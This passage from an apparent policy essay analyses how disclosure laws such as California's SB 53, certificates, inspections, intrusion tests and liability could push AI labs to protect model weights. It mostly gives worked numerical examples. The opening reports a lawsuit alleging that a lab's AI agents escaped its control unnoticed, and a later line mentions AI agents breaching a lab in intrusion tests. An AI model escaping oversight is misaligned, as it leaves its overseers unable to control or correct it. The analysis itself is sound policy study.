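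Bonta's lawsuit shows how long an assurance can go unchecked. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab has found, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

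No court has yet decided who is right. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively. A state attorney general can at least take such a dispute to a judge, but a customer who gets the same answer can only switch to another provider.

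### What SB 53 makes labs publish

California's SB 53 prevents labs from staying completely silent. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

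Section 22757.12 of the state's business code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* reproduces, contains the duties to publish. The table shows the parts most relevant to security.

| Duty under SB 53 | What outsiders still cannot see |
|---|---|
| Publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how the lab protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering | How carefully staff follow it |
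| Review the framework every year, and justify any material change publicly within 30 days | Changes in practice that leave the text as it was |
| Publish a report with each new model that summarises the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' part in them | The results of any tests of the lab's own security |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | Whether a vague statement is true |

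A lab can fulfill a duty to describe its policy without showing how much effort it makes. All five labs in the earlier example could truthfully write that managers regularly review who has access to the weights, whether the reviews were thorough or perfunctory. If the five frameworks read alike, outsiders would still put each lab at 3. The item on security also mentions only model weights, not training code or know-how.

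The law also requires a lab to comply with what it publishes. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation also covers breaking the framework or making a false statement, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Employees can compare the published commitments with what they see at work, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks. For example, if a framework promises access reviews, an engineer who knows that nobody has reviewed the access list for a year can cite that commitment.

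But the same penalty gives a lab a reason to promise little. A lab that promises to patch critical flaws within seven days breaks that promise if one is still unpatched on the eighth day, but it may never clearly break a promise to patch them "promptly."

It is hard to prove that a lab broke its own rule if the lab can later explain what the rule meant. This problem arose in an early dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a campaign group, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's own framework this should have triggered safeguards against a model that works against its developer. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI rejected this reading but called the framework's wording "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the same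 model's safety report. The dispute was about a model's behaviour, but a promise about the security of weights could lead to the same kind of dispute.

SB 53 also allows labs to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This is sensible, given what attackers could learn, but a reader who finds a redaction in the passage on weight security cannot tell whether it hides a strong defence or a missing one. The lab has to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator may be able to find out later.

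The ban on false statements should in principle make a lab's claims about its security more reliable, but the penalty is too small to deter the example lab from lying. Suppose again that $2 billion of the external loss from a breach falls on the lab's customers, and that the lab can recover half the value of any protection it gives them. If it spends $53 million on security but convinces customers that it spends $190 million, they will underestimate their expected losses by about $43 million a year, and the lab can charge them about $22 million more. The Attorney General would have to prove 22 violations every year to cancel that gain. Actually raising its spending to $190 million would cost the lab another $137 million.

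The law also exempts statements that labs make reasonably and in good faith. This protects labs from punishment for honest mistakes, but it gives them another reason not to test their claims too closely.

Older and broader laws may be a greater threat. The title page of Bonta's complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, and he wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. That could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million, but he had grounds for such a case only after a very visible failure.

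The California legislature did not expect disclosure to be enough. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records the legislature's findings that the aim is transparency, but that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as one in which companies design their own practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check that evidence. So far, California has made more progress on disclosure than on checking the evidence.

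In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they do not require any developer to be audited. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says that a state agency's report in November called for mandatory security standards, with licensed organisations testing labs against them and giving regulators unredacted findings.

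If the state adopted this plan, it could restore much of what the unravelling argument depends on, because labs would have independently checked evidence that attackers could not read. But the recommendations are not binding, and legislators could not propose new bills until December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Whether disclosure makes companies more careful

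SB 53 is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on security. Researchers know more about older disclosure laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. American states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without them.

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that adopting a disclosure law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes.

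This effect is modest, and better security may not be the cause. Companies may have guarded their data better, but people who received a warning may also have watched their accounts more closely. The second explanation would not apply well to labs, because nobody can cancel a stolen model the way they can cancel a stolen bank card. The study also counted only the thefts that victims reported, and the laws may have changed how many victims reported them.

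A Delft University of Technology thesis, *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, attributes an increase of at least 50% in breach notifications to the American laws, although some of its data came from registers of official notifications, which would exaggerate the rise. Even so, fewer than 0.05% of American companies reported a breach over eight years. The thesis also cites a British survey in which 88% of companies said they had experienced data theft in 2009 alone. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is too large for definitions to explain fully.

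The thesis has weaker evidence on whether companies then invested more in security, drawn from earlier literature and interviews with Dutch security experts and managers. Some supported the idea, but one expert objected that the law gives companies a reason to send notices, which may be cheaper than improving their security.

Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014), in *Public disclosure of data breaches*, use a model to explain why disclosure might lead to more prevention. A firm first decides how much to spend on preventing a breach. If a breach happens and stays secret, the firm pays only to investigate and repair the damage. If it becomes public, the firm also bears the cost of notices, lost reputation and part of its customers' losses, though it can spend money to limit these costs. Disclosure therefore makes a breach more expensive, so the firm spends more on prevention at the start. In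 their illustrative example, having to disclose would raise the firm's spending on prevention by 23% and lower its chance of a breach from 26% to 22%.

The real effect could be larger, because investigation is the main cost of a breach in those numbers. Romanosky and colleagues also cite a Ponemon Institute survey in which investigation made up only about $0.4 million of the $5.4 million average cost, while lost business and goodwill made up more than half.

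Publicity encourages prevention, but it also makes disclosure more damaging to labs, which tempts them to conceal breaches. A regulator who keeps reports confidential to get early warnings will need some other way to encourage prevention.

Romanosky and colleagues also find that a firm should bear some but not all of its customers' losses, because customers who expect full compensation take too little care. This argument is weaker for labs, because a hospital can improve its own defences against hackers but cannot stop them from stealing a lab's model.

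Their model leaves out breaches that never become public, partly on the grounds that, according to privacy lawyers, firms are well aware of the consequences of illegally hiding one. That may be reasonable for customer records, which tend to turn up in fraud cases eventually. But the theft outsiders fear most is a foreign state copying an AI model's weights. The state would have every reason to keep the copy secret, so the threat of publicity may do less to prevent this kind of theft than any other.

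## When a certificate tells careful labs from careless ones

A customer who doubts a lab's own account of its security might believe a certificate from someone who has checked. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when such evidence is informative. In its model, employers cannot see which applicants are able, but able people need less effort to get a degree. If the extra pay for graduates makes a degree worthwhile only for able people, a degree reveals ability, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

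The same reasoning applies to security. Let B be the yearly value of a certificate to a lab, for instance through higher prices. The certificate separates labs only if

cost to a careful lab < B < cost to a careless lab

If B is higher than both costs, every lab applies, and if it is lower than both, none does. In either case, outsiders learn nothing from whether a lab applies.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) extends this condition to tests that can give wrong results. In its model, a company pays an entry fee and then earns an amount that depends on its test results. Compliant companies, and only those, must expect to earn more than the fee.

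Suppose a security test passes 95% of careful labs and 60% of careless ones. If passing is worth B to a lab, an application fee keeps out only the careless labs when it is between 0.60B and 0.95B. By the earlier estimate, the example lab could charge its customers about $22 million a year more if they believed it was careful. Using that as B, the fee would have to be between $13 million and $21 million. Ordinary security audits cost far less, so careless labs can expect to gain by applying too.

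### Why passing might cost a careless lab more

Every lab pays the same audit fee, so any difference in cost must come from what the auditor requires. A careful lab already has the logs, access reviews and trained staff, while a careless lab has much less in place. If an auditor could verify $190 million of effort, the careless version of the example lab would need to spend another $137 million to pass, which it would not do for $22 million. If the auditor reads only written policies, the careless lab can pass by paying a consultant to write them.

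Careful labs also need fewer attempts to pass. But when it is easy to reapply, a careless lab can keep trying. If careless labs had a 60% chance of passing on each attempt, 94% of them would pass within three tries.

Telling careful labs from careless ones does not by itself make any lab more careful. If the example lab is careless, becoming careful would cost it a net $94 million a year and raise its chance of passing from 60% to 95%. That is worth doing only if the certificate brings in at least $270 million a year. With a stricter test that passed only 10% of careless labs, about $110 million would be enough.

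Customers are unlikely to pay that much, but a government could offer more by buying only from certified labs. Mitch and colleagues outline such a scheme for federal purchases. They expect it to reach only the labs that want federal business, and warn that strict requirements might deter those labs.

### Who applies

Suppose half of all labs are careful and every lab applies for a certificate. If the test passes 95% of the careful labs and 60% of the careless ones, 61% of certified labs are careful, so customers learn only a little from seeing a certificate. They learn much more from its absence, because only 11% of the labs without one are careful.

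These figures change if some careful labs don't apply. A lab with a strong reputation may see no need for a certificate, or may not want auditors to see its defences. If every careless lab applies but only half of the careful ones do, 44% of certified labs are careful, compared with 57% of uncertified labs. Customers would then do better to choose an uncertified lab. With this test, this happens whenever fewer than about 63% of careful labs apply. This is adverse selection, since the labs that apply are worse than average.

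### Evidence from website seals

Some companies have apparently paid for certificates that give people reason to trust them less. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves.

Edelman judged the sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 popular sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 popular sites without the seal. A trustworthy site was less than half as likely as an untrustworthy one to have the seal, a likelihood ratio of about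 0.45.

The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It was weaker, but still statistically significant, among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy, and that some of the worst sites Edelman named had left the programme. An overly strict test might exaggerate both failure rates, but it would not obviously explain why certified sites failed twice as often as others.

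A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites among the 287 it certified. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The two organisations charged similar fees, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, so the difference probably came from how they checked applicants. But the evidence is weak with only three bad sites, and Edelman's estimate for the sites with downloads or forms points the other way.

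TRUSTe's seal also seems to have lost value gradually. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 it certified in January 2006. Edelman had no data on how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed their behavior had not changed. He suggests that users learn slowly, which lets bad sites profit for a while from the reputation of the good sites that joined first.

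Edelman's study of websites is weak evidence that certified AI labs are worse than uncertified ones, because AI labs have different customers. Large business customers often insist on a certificate, so a careful lab can't easily do without one. These customers also employ people who can read an audit report, which online shoppers do not. The study is better evidence that a certifier who accepts applicants' own accounts will attract applicants who should fail. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants, but thorough checks are much easier to carry out at five labs than at half a million websites.

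### Why certifiers prefer a simple pass

A certificate would be more useful if it gave each lab a precise grade. But *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows why a certifier with no competitors may prefer to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

Suppose the five labs with security scores from 1 to 5 can now prove their scores only through a certifier, and each values every point in outsiders' estimate of its score at $1 million. If the certifier publishes exact scores, it can earn at most $4.5 million, by charging $1.5 million each to the labs scoring 3, 4 and 5. If it instead gives the same pass to every lab that scores at least 2, outsiders will estimate each certified lab's score at 3.5 and the remaining lab's at 1. The certifier can then charge four labs almost $2.5 million each and earn nearly $10 million.

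A lab scoring 2 pays this much because without the pass, outsiders would take it for the worst lab. The coarse certificate gives a lab just below the line a strong incentive to reach it, but a lab that has the pass gains nothing by improving to 3 or 5.

How demanding the certificate's standard is therefore matters a great deal. *Security Audits Revisited* (Böhme, 2012) uses a model of firms that can be breached through one another to examine when security audits are worth having. It finds that basic audits are hardly ever useful and that an audit's thoroughness has to suit the situation.

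A basic audit can be useless. Requiring the example lab to put $40 million into security would change nothing, because it already spends $53 million. But a standard above about $620 million would cost society more than having no standard.

Requirements that would each work alone can also fail in combination. Suppose a standard requires a lab to pass at least 40% of surprise checks on its alert desk and at least 40% on its server-room doors. A lab with one security team could assign it to alerts on odd days and doors on even days. The lab would pass half of each kind of check and meet the standard, while leaving an intruder one unguarded way in every day.

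Singh and colleagues prove more generally that if a company can mix non-compliant practices to produce results that count as compliant, no scheme of rewards based on those results can exclude every non-compliant company and keep every compliant one. A regulator can tighten the requirements to rule out such mixtures, but some compliant companies will then fail too.

### Effort that the test does not measure

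Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, a reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on encouraging curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the principal may do better with a weak reward for the measured task, or even a fixed wage.

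For a numerical version, suppose a certificate covers half of the example lab's original 20% risk. The other half depends on things the auditor does not measure, such as whether staff read alerts and refuse risky exceptions. If the lab spends a on the covered half and b on the rest, in millions of dollars a year, its chance of a breach is

0.1 / (0.2a + 1) + 0.1 / (0.2b + 1)

The lab does best to split its $53 million evenly, which gives the same 3.2% chance of a breach as before. If the certificate requires $50 million on the covered half and the lab can't increase its total, it has about $3 million left for the unmeasured half, and its chance of a breach rises to 7%. If the lab finds the extra money and keeps spending about $27 million on the unmeasured half, the chance falls to 2.5%. The certificate raises the chance of a breach only if the lab cuts its unmeasured spending by more than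 about a third, to below $17 million.

Whether certification takes effort away from other security work probably depends more on people than on money. A rich lab can pay for a certificate without cutting the rest of its security budget, but it may not be able to hire more experienced engineers quickly, and engineers who spend a week collecting screenshots for an auditor can't spend that week looking for intruders. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A lab could do this with a separate compliance team, provided that team doesn't have to keep asking the engineers for help.

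### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Business customers commonly ask technology companies for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2, while ISO 27001 is an international standard. A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. Customers often treat a SOC 2 report as a certificate, though it is technically an auditor's report.

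| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | An accounting firm | A certification body |
| What the auditor examines | Whether the company's controls worked over a period, often 6 to 12 months | Whether the company has a working system for assessing and managing security risks |
| Who chooses what it covers | Mainly the company | The company |
| What customers see | A confidential report listing the tests and any failures | A certificate and a short statement of what it covers |
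| How often auditors return | Usually every year | Every year, with a full renewal every three |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both advertised SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates to business customers. A certificate that both labs hold cannot help a customer choose between them, but the failures listed in their SOC 2 reports might.

Both schemes leave the audited company a good deal of control. *Can Audits Help Us Trust Third Parties*, a page from the network-security company F5, points out that the audited company decides what its own ISO 27001 audit covers. A lab could have a valid certificate that covers the service its customers use but not the research systems on which it trains new models. If the weights are also on those systems, a thief can get them without touching anything the auditor examined.

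InfoLawGroup's *Information Security Standards and Certifications in Contracting* (2010) notes that security standards typically call for a risk assessment instead of prescribing particular defences. This is reasonable, since a hospital and a bank need different protection, but a lab that underestimates foreign intelligence services can choose weak defences and still follow the procedure.

An older American type of audit, SAS 70, had a similar weakness. Jonathan Gossels, the president of a security firm, told CFO magazine that some SAS 70 audits looked only at a company's existing policies. Such an audit might not uncover servers installed with their default passwords if the company had no policy against them. SOC 2 improves on this by setting common criteria, but companies still design their own controls to meet them.

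Auditors also rely heavily on samples of records. For example, a SOC 2 auditor who wants to know whether managers review access to a sensitive system will ask for a sample of signed forms from past reviews. The forms show that the reviews took place, but not that they were thorough.

Neither scheme specifies how capable an attacker a company must be able to stop. Both cover staff screening, physical security and suppliers, all of which matter for protecting weights. But a lab can satisfy both without showing that it could stop a bribed engineer from copying the weights, and neither requires it to limit access to a few dozen people or keep the weights in an isolated facility. Of the three compliance schemes that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI developers, only the one with government enforcement includes explicit goals for protecting against state attackers.

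Certificates also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to AI systems can make parts of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each conclusion come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those change. For instance, if a lab gave a new group of researchers access to the weights a month after its yearly SOC 2 report, the report would not reflect that decision.

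### Whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches

It is hard to tell whether certification reduces breaches. Large companies are more likely to have certificates and also attract more attackers, and companies with better monitoring discover more of their breaches. Simply comparing certified and uncertified companies could therefore make certification look useless or even harmful when it helps.

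*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compared similar American hospitals before and after some of them attested that they met federal standards for electronic health records. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not continue to improve the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

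The study supports the claim that meeting a standard can reduce some ordinary breaches. Hospitals mostly face criminals and careless employees, and the study gives no reason to expect that meeting a standard would protect a lab from an employee paid by a foreign state.

Individual failures of certified companies are easier to find than good comparisons between certified and uncertified ones. The American retailer Target held a certificate of compliance with the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, and by mid-December thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards. Certified companies could still be safer on average.

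The same comparison isn't feasible for AI labs, because there are too few of them and known breaches are too rare.

### The case for certificates

Certificates are most useful for labs that do the least about security. If a lab like the one in the example had made no extra effort, a certificate that forced it to spend $10 million on basic controls would cut its yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. These controls do little to stop an intelligence service, but many intruders are ordinary criminals, and a new, fast-growing lab may well have neglected the basics.

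A minimum standard can also work alongside liability. In Lam's (2015) model, software vendors can spend money on deterring attacks and on limiting the damage. A minimum standard combined with partial liability can lead to the best mix of the two, but making vendors pay for all the harm does not.

Annual audits also require a lab to log who accessed which systems and keep evidence of its access reviews. These records may not show how carefully anyone worked, but an investigator can use them after a breach.

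A certificate also gives customers something specific to ask for. A small business could not negotiate its own inspection of OpenAI, but it can refuse to buy without a current SOC 2 report. The security researcher samczsun argues in *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks* that audits which expire every year are the best way for a company to show that it is keeping up with new threats. Insurers also need outside evidence, because a company that wants a low premium has a reason to overstate its security. *Cyber-Insurance as a Signaling Game* (Laszka, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2018) examines how an insurer can combine companies' self-reports with outside audits.

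Customers' demands depend on what they could lose. A company that sends its records to a lab wants the lab to protect those records, and may not care whether the audit covers the model weights. Mitch and colleagues expect an industry-run certification scheme to have fairly lenient requirements, because strict ones would discourage labs from joining. They add that labs might follow rules they helped write more sincerely than rules imposed on them. But if stolen weights would mostly harm people who aren't the lab's customers, someone other than those customers has to insist that the certificate cover the weights.

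## Inspections, intrusion tests and required controls

A government can require checks that a lab's customers have no reason to ask for. It can send inspectors, hire people to try to break in, or mandate specific controls by law. These measures influence a lab's effort before a theft happens, so they do not depend on anyone detecting one.

### The inspection condition

Suppose a regulator orders the example lab to put $190 million a year into security. The lab would prefer to spend $53 million, which would leave it about $94 million a year better off even after counting its own higher risk of a breach. Let p be the chance of an inspection in any year, d the chance that an inspection finds the shortfall, F the penalty, and G the lab's yearly gain from falling short. A risk-neutral lab will comply if

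p × d × F > G

For the example lab, G is $93.5 million before rounding. The penalty therefore has to be larger than these amounts:

| Chance of an inspection each year | Shortfalls that inspectors find | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | $187 million |
| 25% | 50% | $748 million |
| 100% | 5% | $1.9 billion |
| 25% | 5% | $7.5 billion |

If the regulator could act only after a detected breach, it would need a $40.5 billion fine to enforce the same standard. A lab that fell short would then have less than a 0.2% chance of paying in any year, compared with 50% in the top row of the table. The example lab could pay a $187 million fine out of its revenue, so a lab's ability to pay matters much less than it would with a $40.5 billion fine.

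Society gains about $296 million a year when the lab raises its security spending from $53 million to $190 million, so inspecting each lab could be worthwhile even if it cost a regulator tens of millions of dollars a year.

The condition assumes that labs can't predict when inspectors will come. If inspectors came exactly every fourth year, a lab could comply in that year and save money in the other three. No penalty would prevent this unless old records showed what had happened between visits. Complying only for inspections is easier with tasks like reading alerts carefully, which a lab can do for a week, than with skilled staff, who are hard to hire for a single year.

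Small shortfalls are also harder to find than large ones, so a lab may spend slightly less than the rule requires. Suppose the chance of discovery rises in proportion to the shortfall and reaches 50% when the lab spends $53 million. With yearly inspections, a $187 million penalty would then raise the lab's spending only to about $102 million, and full compliance would require a $246 million penalty.

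Inspectors' mistakes also raise the required penalty. If they wrongly fault 10% of compliant labs, the penalty must rise from $187 million to $234 million, and a compliant lab will pay an average of about $23 million a year.

The hardest part of meeting the condition is making d, the chance of finding the shortfall, high enough. An inspector can notice a missing firewall, but a team that usually ignores its security alerts will probably read them while the inspector is in the building. If ignoring alerts saves a lab $20 million a year and a yearly inspection has a 2% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter it.

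A regulator may also struggle to keep inspecting. If the threat of inspection makes labs comply, inspectors find almost no violations, and whoever pays for them may conclude that inspections are a waste of money. Once the inspections stop, labs have no reason to comply.

### Paying labs that pass

A government could reward labs for good security instead of fining them for bad security, for instance with a contract that a careless lab would lose. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, analyse this arrangement. In their model, a company earns a payment T for its work and can save κ by ignoring safety measures. If it does so, harm occurs with probability α, and an inspection takes place with probability β and always reveals the neglect. The company loses the payment in either case, so it will behave safely if

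T × [1 − (1 − α)(1 − β)] ≥ κ

Without inspections, β is zero and the condition becomes αT ≥ κ, so the payment has to be very large if harm is rare. Fallah and Jordan prove that, without inspections, no payment proportional to the earnings from the company's work will secure safe conduct if α is below κ divided by the maximum expected value of those earnings.

For the example lab, κ, the net cost of complying, is $93.5 million. If the lab neglects security, it has a 3.2% chance of a breach each year, and if one breach in ten comes to light, α is about 0.3%. Without inspections, a government contract would have to be worth about $30 billion a year to make the lab comply. If inspections have a 50% chance of catching the neglect each year, the required value falls to about $186 million.

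When inspections become more expensive, the best contract in this model has fewer of them and a higher payment. When safety itself becomes more expensive, the payment also rises, but the number of inspections may fall, because the company has more to lose if an inspector catches it.

When the inspection budget is limited, companies can gain by making themselves hard to inspect. Fallah and Jordan give an example in which companies differ only in how much it costs to inspect them, and the principal concentrates on the cheaper ones and leaves many of the more expensive ones uninspected. A lab could make itself harder to inspect by scattering its logs across a dozen systems or insisting that a lawyer attend every interview. A regulator can discourage such tactics by treating obstruction itself as a violation.

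The model assumes that the harm is infinitely bad for the principal, so the principal won't accept an unsafe company at any price. A real government has other uses for its money, so it would sometimes tolerate more risk.

### What an intrusion test adds

An inspector can check whether staff read their alerts by setting one off. In an intrusion test, people working for the regulator try to break into the lab. Their success depends on how attentive staff are and how quickly they patch software, as well as on the lab's equipment. For example, a tester can pose as a senior researcher who needs a copy of the weights before a deadline and see whether anyone refuses.

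Suppose careful labs resist an intrusion test 80% of the time and careless labs 20%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it should raise a regulator's confidence that a lab is careful from 50% to 80%. Two independent passes have a ratio of 16 and should raise that confidence from 50% to 94%. Even if every breach came to light, a lab would have to go about 63 years without one to provide as much evidence as a single pass.

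The regulator could also fine labs that fail a test. With one test a year, the fine would have to be about $156 million to make the example lab comply, and a careful lab would pay $31 million a year on average because it fails one test in five. If the regulator ran two independent tests a year and fined only labs that failed both, the same fine would still make the lab comply, but a careful lab would pay only about $6 million a year on average.

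These advantages depend on the second test being independent of the first. If the same team tries the same routes again, it may simply repeat the first result. If there is a 50% chance of this, two passes have a likelihood ratio of 6 instead of 16. A regulator would learn more by sending a different team that uses different methods.

A careless lab that knows the date of a test can prepare by patching its software and warning its staff the week before. A few people at the lab have to know about any test so that they can stop colleagues from calling the police or shutting down the servers, but the security team doesn't have to be among them.

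The strength of the testers matters just as much. A pass means little if the testers are much weaker than the attackers of interest, because almost any lab would keep them out. Very strong testers can break into almost any lab, so failing against them is also weak evidence of poor security. The table illustrates this with invented success rates.

| Test | Careful labs that resist | Careless labs that resist | Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of careful | Likelihood ratio of a failure, in favour of careless |
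|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced, well-matched testers | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Announced in advance | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 2 |
| Weak testers | 98% | 90% | 1.1 | 5 |
| Very strong testers | 5% | 1% | 5 | 1.04 |

It would take ten independent passes of the announced test to provide as much evidence as two passes of the unannounced one.

Hired testers also can't do everything a spy would. They can send staff deceptive emails but can't threaten an engineer's family. The lab in the earlier example had a 41% chance of a breach, mostly from bribery. A test limited to software and passwords would succeed there only about 2% of the time.

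The standard for a strong tester also changes quickly. Anthropic withstood intrusion tests by Cathedral's human researchers but not by its AI agents. Government testers may come closer to matching a foreign intelligence service. Mitch and colleagues include independent government intrusion tests in the strictest of their proposed schemes, and suggest giving labs more access to such tests even without new regulation.

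### Entry rules that careless labs avoid

A regulator could go further and let a lab sell its models only if it did well enough on such tests. By the same condition from Singh and colleagues, compliant companies, and only those, must then expect to earn more than the entry fee.

Suppose permission to sell is worth $5 billion a year to a lab. If the lab needs to pass only one test, and careless labs pass 20% of the time, the entry fee has to be $1 billion to keep them out. If it needs to pass at least three of five independent tests, careful labs pass 94% of the time and careless labs 6%, so a fee of about $290 million is enough.

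That fee would also keep out a small, careful lab whose permission to sell was worth only $250 million. A regulator could scale the fee to each lab's expected profits, but the lab can estimate these profits better than the regulator can.

Intrusion tests can catch a lab that alternates between inadequate practices, which a checklist can miss. A lab that monitors its alerts on odd days and guards its doors on even days can pass separate checks on each, but a tester who is allowed to try both on the same day will always get in. In Singh and colleagues' terms, a single requirement on the share of intrusions a lab resists can work, because if each practice resists too small a share, so does a mixture of them.

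### Required controls

If the law lists the controls a lab must have, the lab knows in advance what to do and inspectors know what to look for. But the regulator first has to decide how much security is enough, even though it knows less about the lab's systems than the lab does.

Some mistakes in setting the required effort cost much more than others. If the example lab's initial vulnerability were 10% instead of the assumed 20%, a rule requiring $190 million of effort would waste about $17 million a year. If a breach would cost outsiders $98 billion instead of the assumed $18 billion, the same rule would leave society about $306 million a year worse off than the best rule. A regulator who is unsure how much harm a stolen model could do therefore has some reason to err on the strict side.

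Rules also go out of date. If attackers' tools improved until each dollar spent on security was half as effective, the yearly chance of a breach at a lab that kept spending the required $190 million would rise from 1.0% to 1.9%. The strictest scheme in Mitch and colleagues combines requirements for particular controls with requirements based on outcomes and on each lab's level of risk, to limit this problem. A rule that requires labs to keep out criminal syndicates will last longer than one that requires a type of firewall, but it is harder to check.

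Required controls can also draw effort away from security work that isn't on the list, just as a certificate can. Suppose the controls cover half of the example lab's risk and require the socially best level of spending on that half, $95 million. If the lab keeps spending about $27 million on the other half, its chance of a breach falls from 3.2% to 2.1%.

### A weak rule on one party

When several companies share responsibility for safety, a rule that binds only one of them can lead another to do less. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The creator first chooses a level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety.

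In a numerical version, each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and a company that adds x units pays x². Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the final safety level is 2 and each makes a profit of 3.

If the law requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8, the creator can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to supply the full 1.8. The creator's profit rises to 3.6 and the specialist's falls to 0.36, while the final safety level falls from 2 to 1.8.

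Suitable rules for both companies can do better than no regulation. If the rules require the creator to supply 1.2 units and the specialist to bring the total to 2.4, each makes a profit of 3.36. Both benefit from the other's extra effort, which neither would have made voluntarily.

A similar problem could arise if a lab stored its weights with a cloud company and the law set security standards only for the cloud company. Such a rule backfires because it binds only the company that acts last, so the result is not an argument against rules for labs themselves. It also backfires only if one company can make up for the other's neglect, and a cloud company's security controls do nothing about a bribed engineer at the lab.

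### Rules and liability together

A regulator can combine required controls with penalties for breaches, and in Shavell's 1983 model the best policy often does. A rule sets a minimum level of care for everyone, and liability leads the most dangerous parties to take more. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would with a rule alone, which spares the safer parties some unnecessary care.

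Take again two labs like the example lab, one of which could cause outsiders $8 billion of harm and the other $28 billion. If 60% of breaches lead to a penalty equal to the full harm, the average yearly waste per lab, compared with ideal spending at each, is:

- $14 million with a rule alone, which requires $190 million from both
- $9 million with liability alone
- $7 million with liability and a rule that requires only $131 million

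When the rule and liability are combined, the rule leads the less dangerous lab to spend exactly the right amount, and liability leads the more dangerous lab to spend $184 million.

Adding liability to the rule stops helping when penalties are unlikely. If only one breach in ten led to a penalty, neither lab would spend more than the rule required. Shavell proves that in such cases liability adds nothing to the best rule. For these two labs, the combination is better than the rule alone only if q is above about 0.48, far more than anyone could expect for silent thefts of model weights.

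But Shavell assumes that the rule covers everything that matters and that everyone complies. If the rule covers only half of the example lab's risk, even weak liability reduces the remaining risk. With q at 0.1, a charge for the full external loss would raise spending on the uncovered half from $27 million to $39 million and cut the chance of a breach from 2.1% to 1.6%. Liability is worth keeping as a supplement to rules, mainly because it rewards effort that inspectors cannot see.

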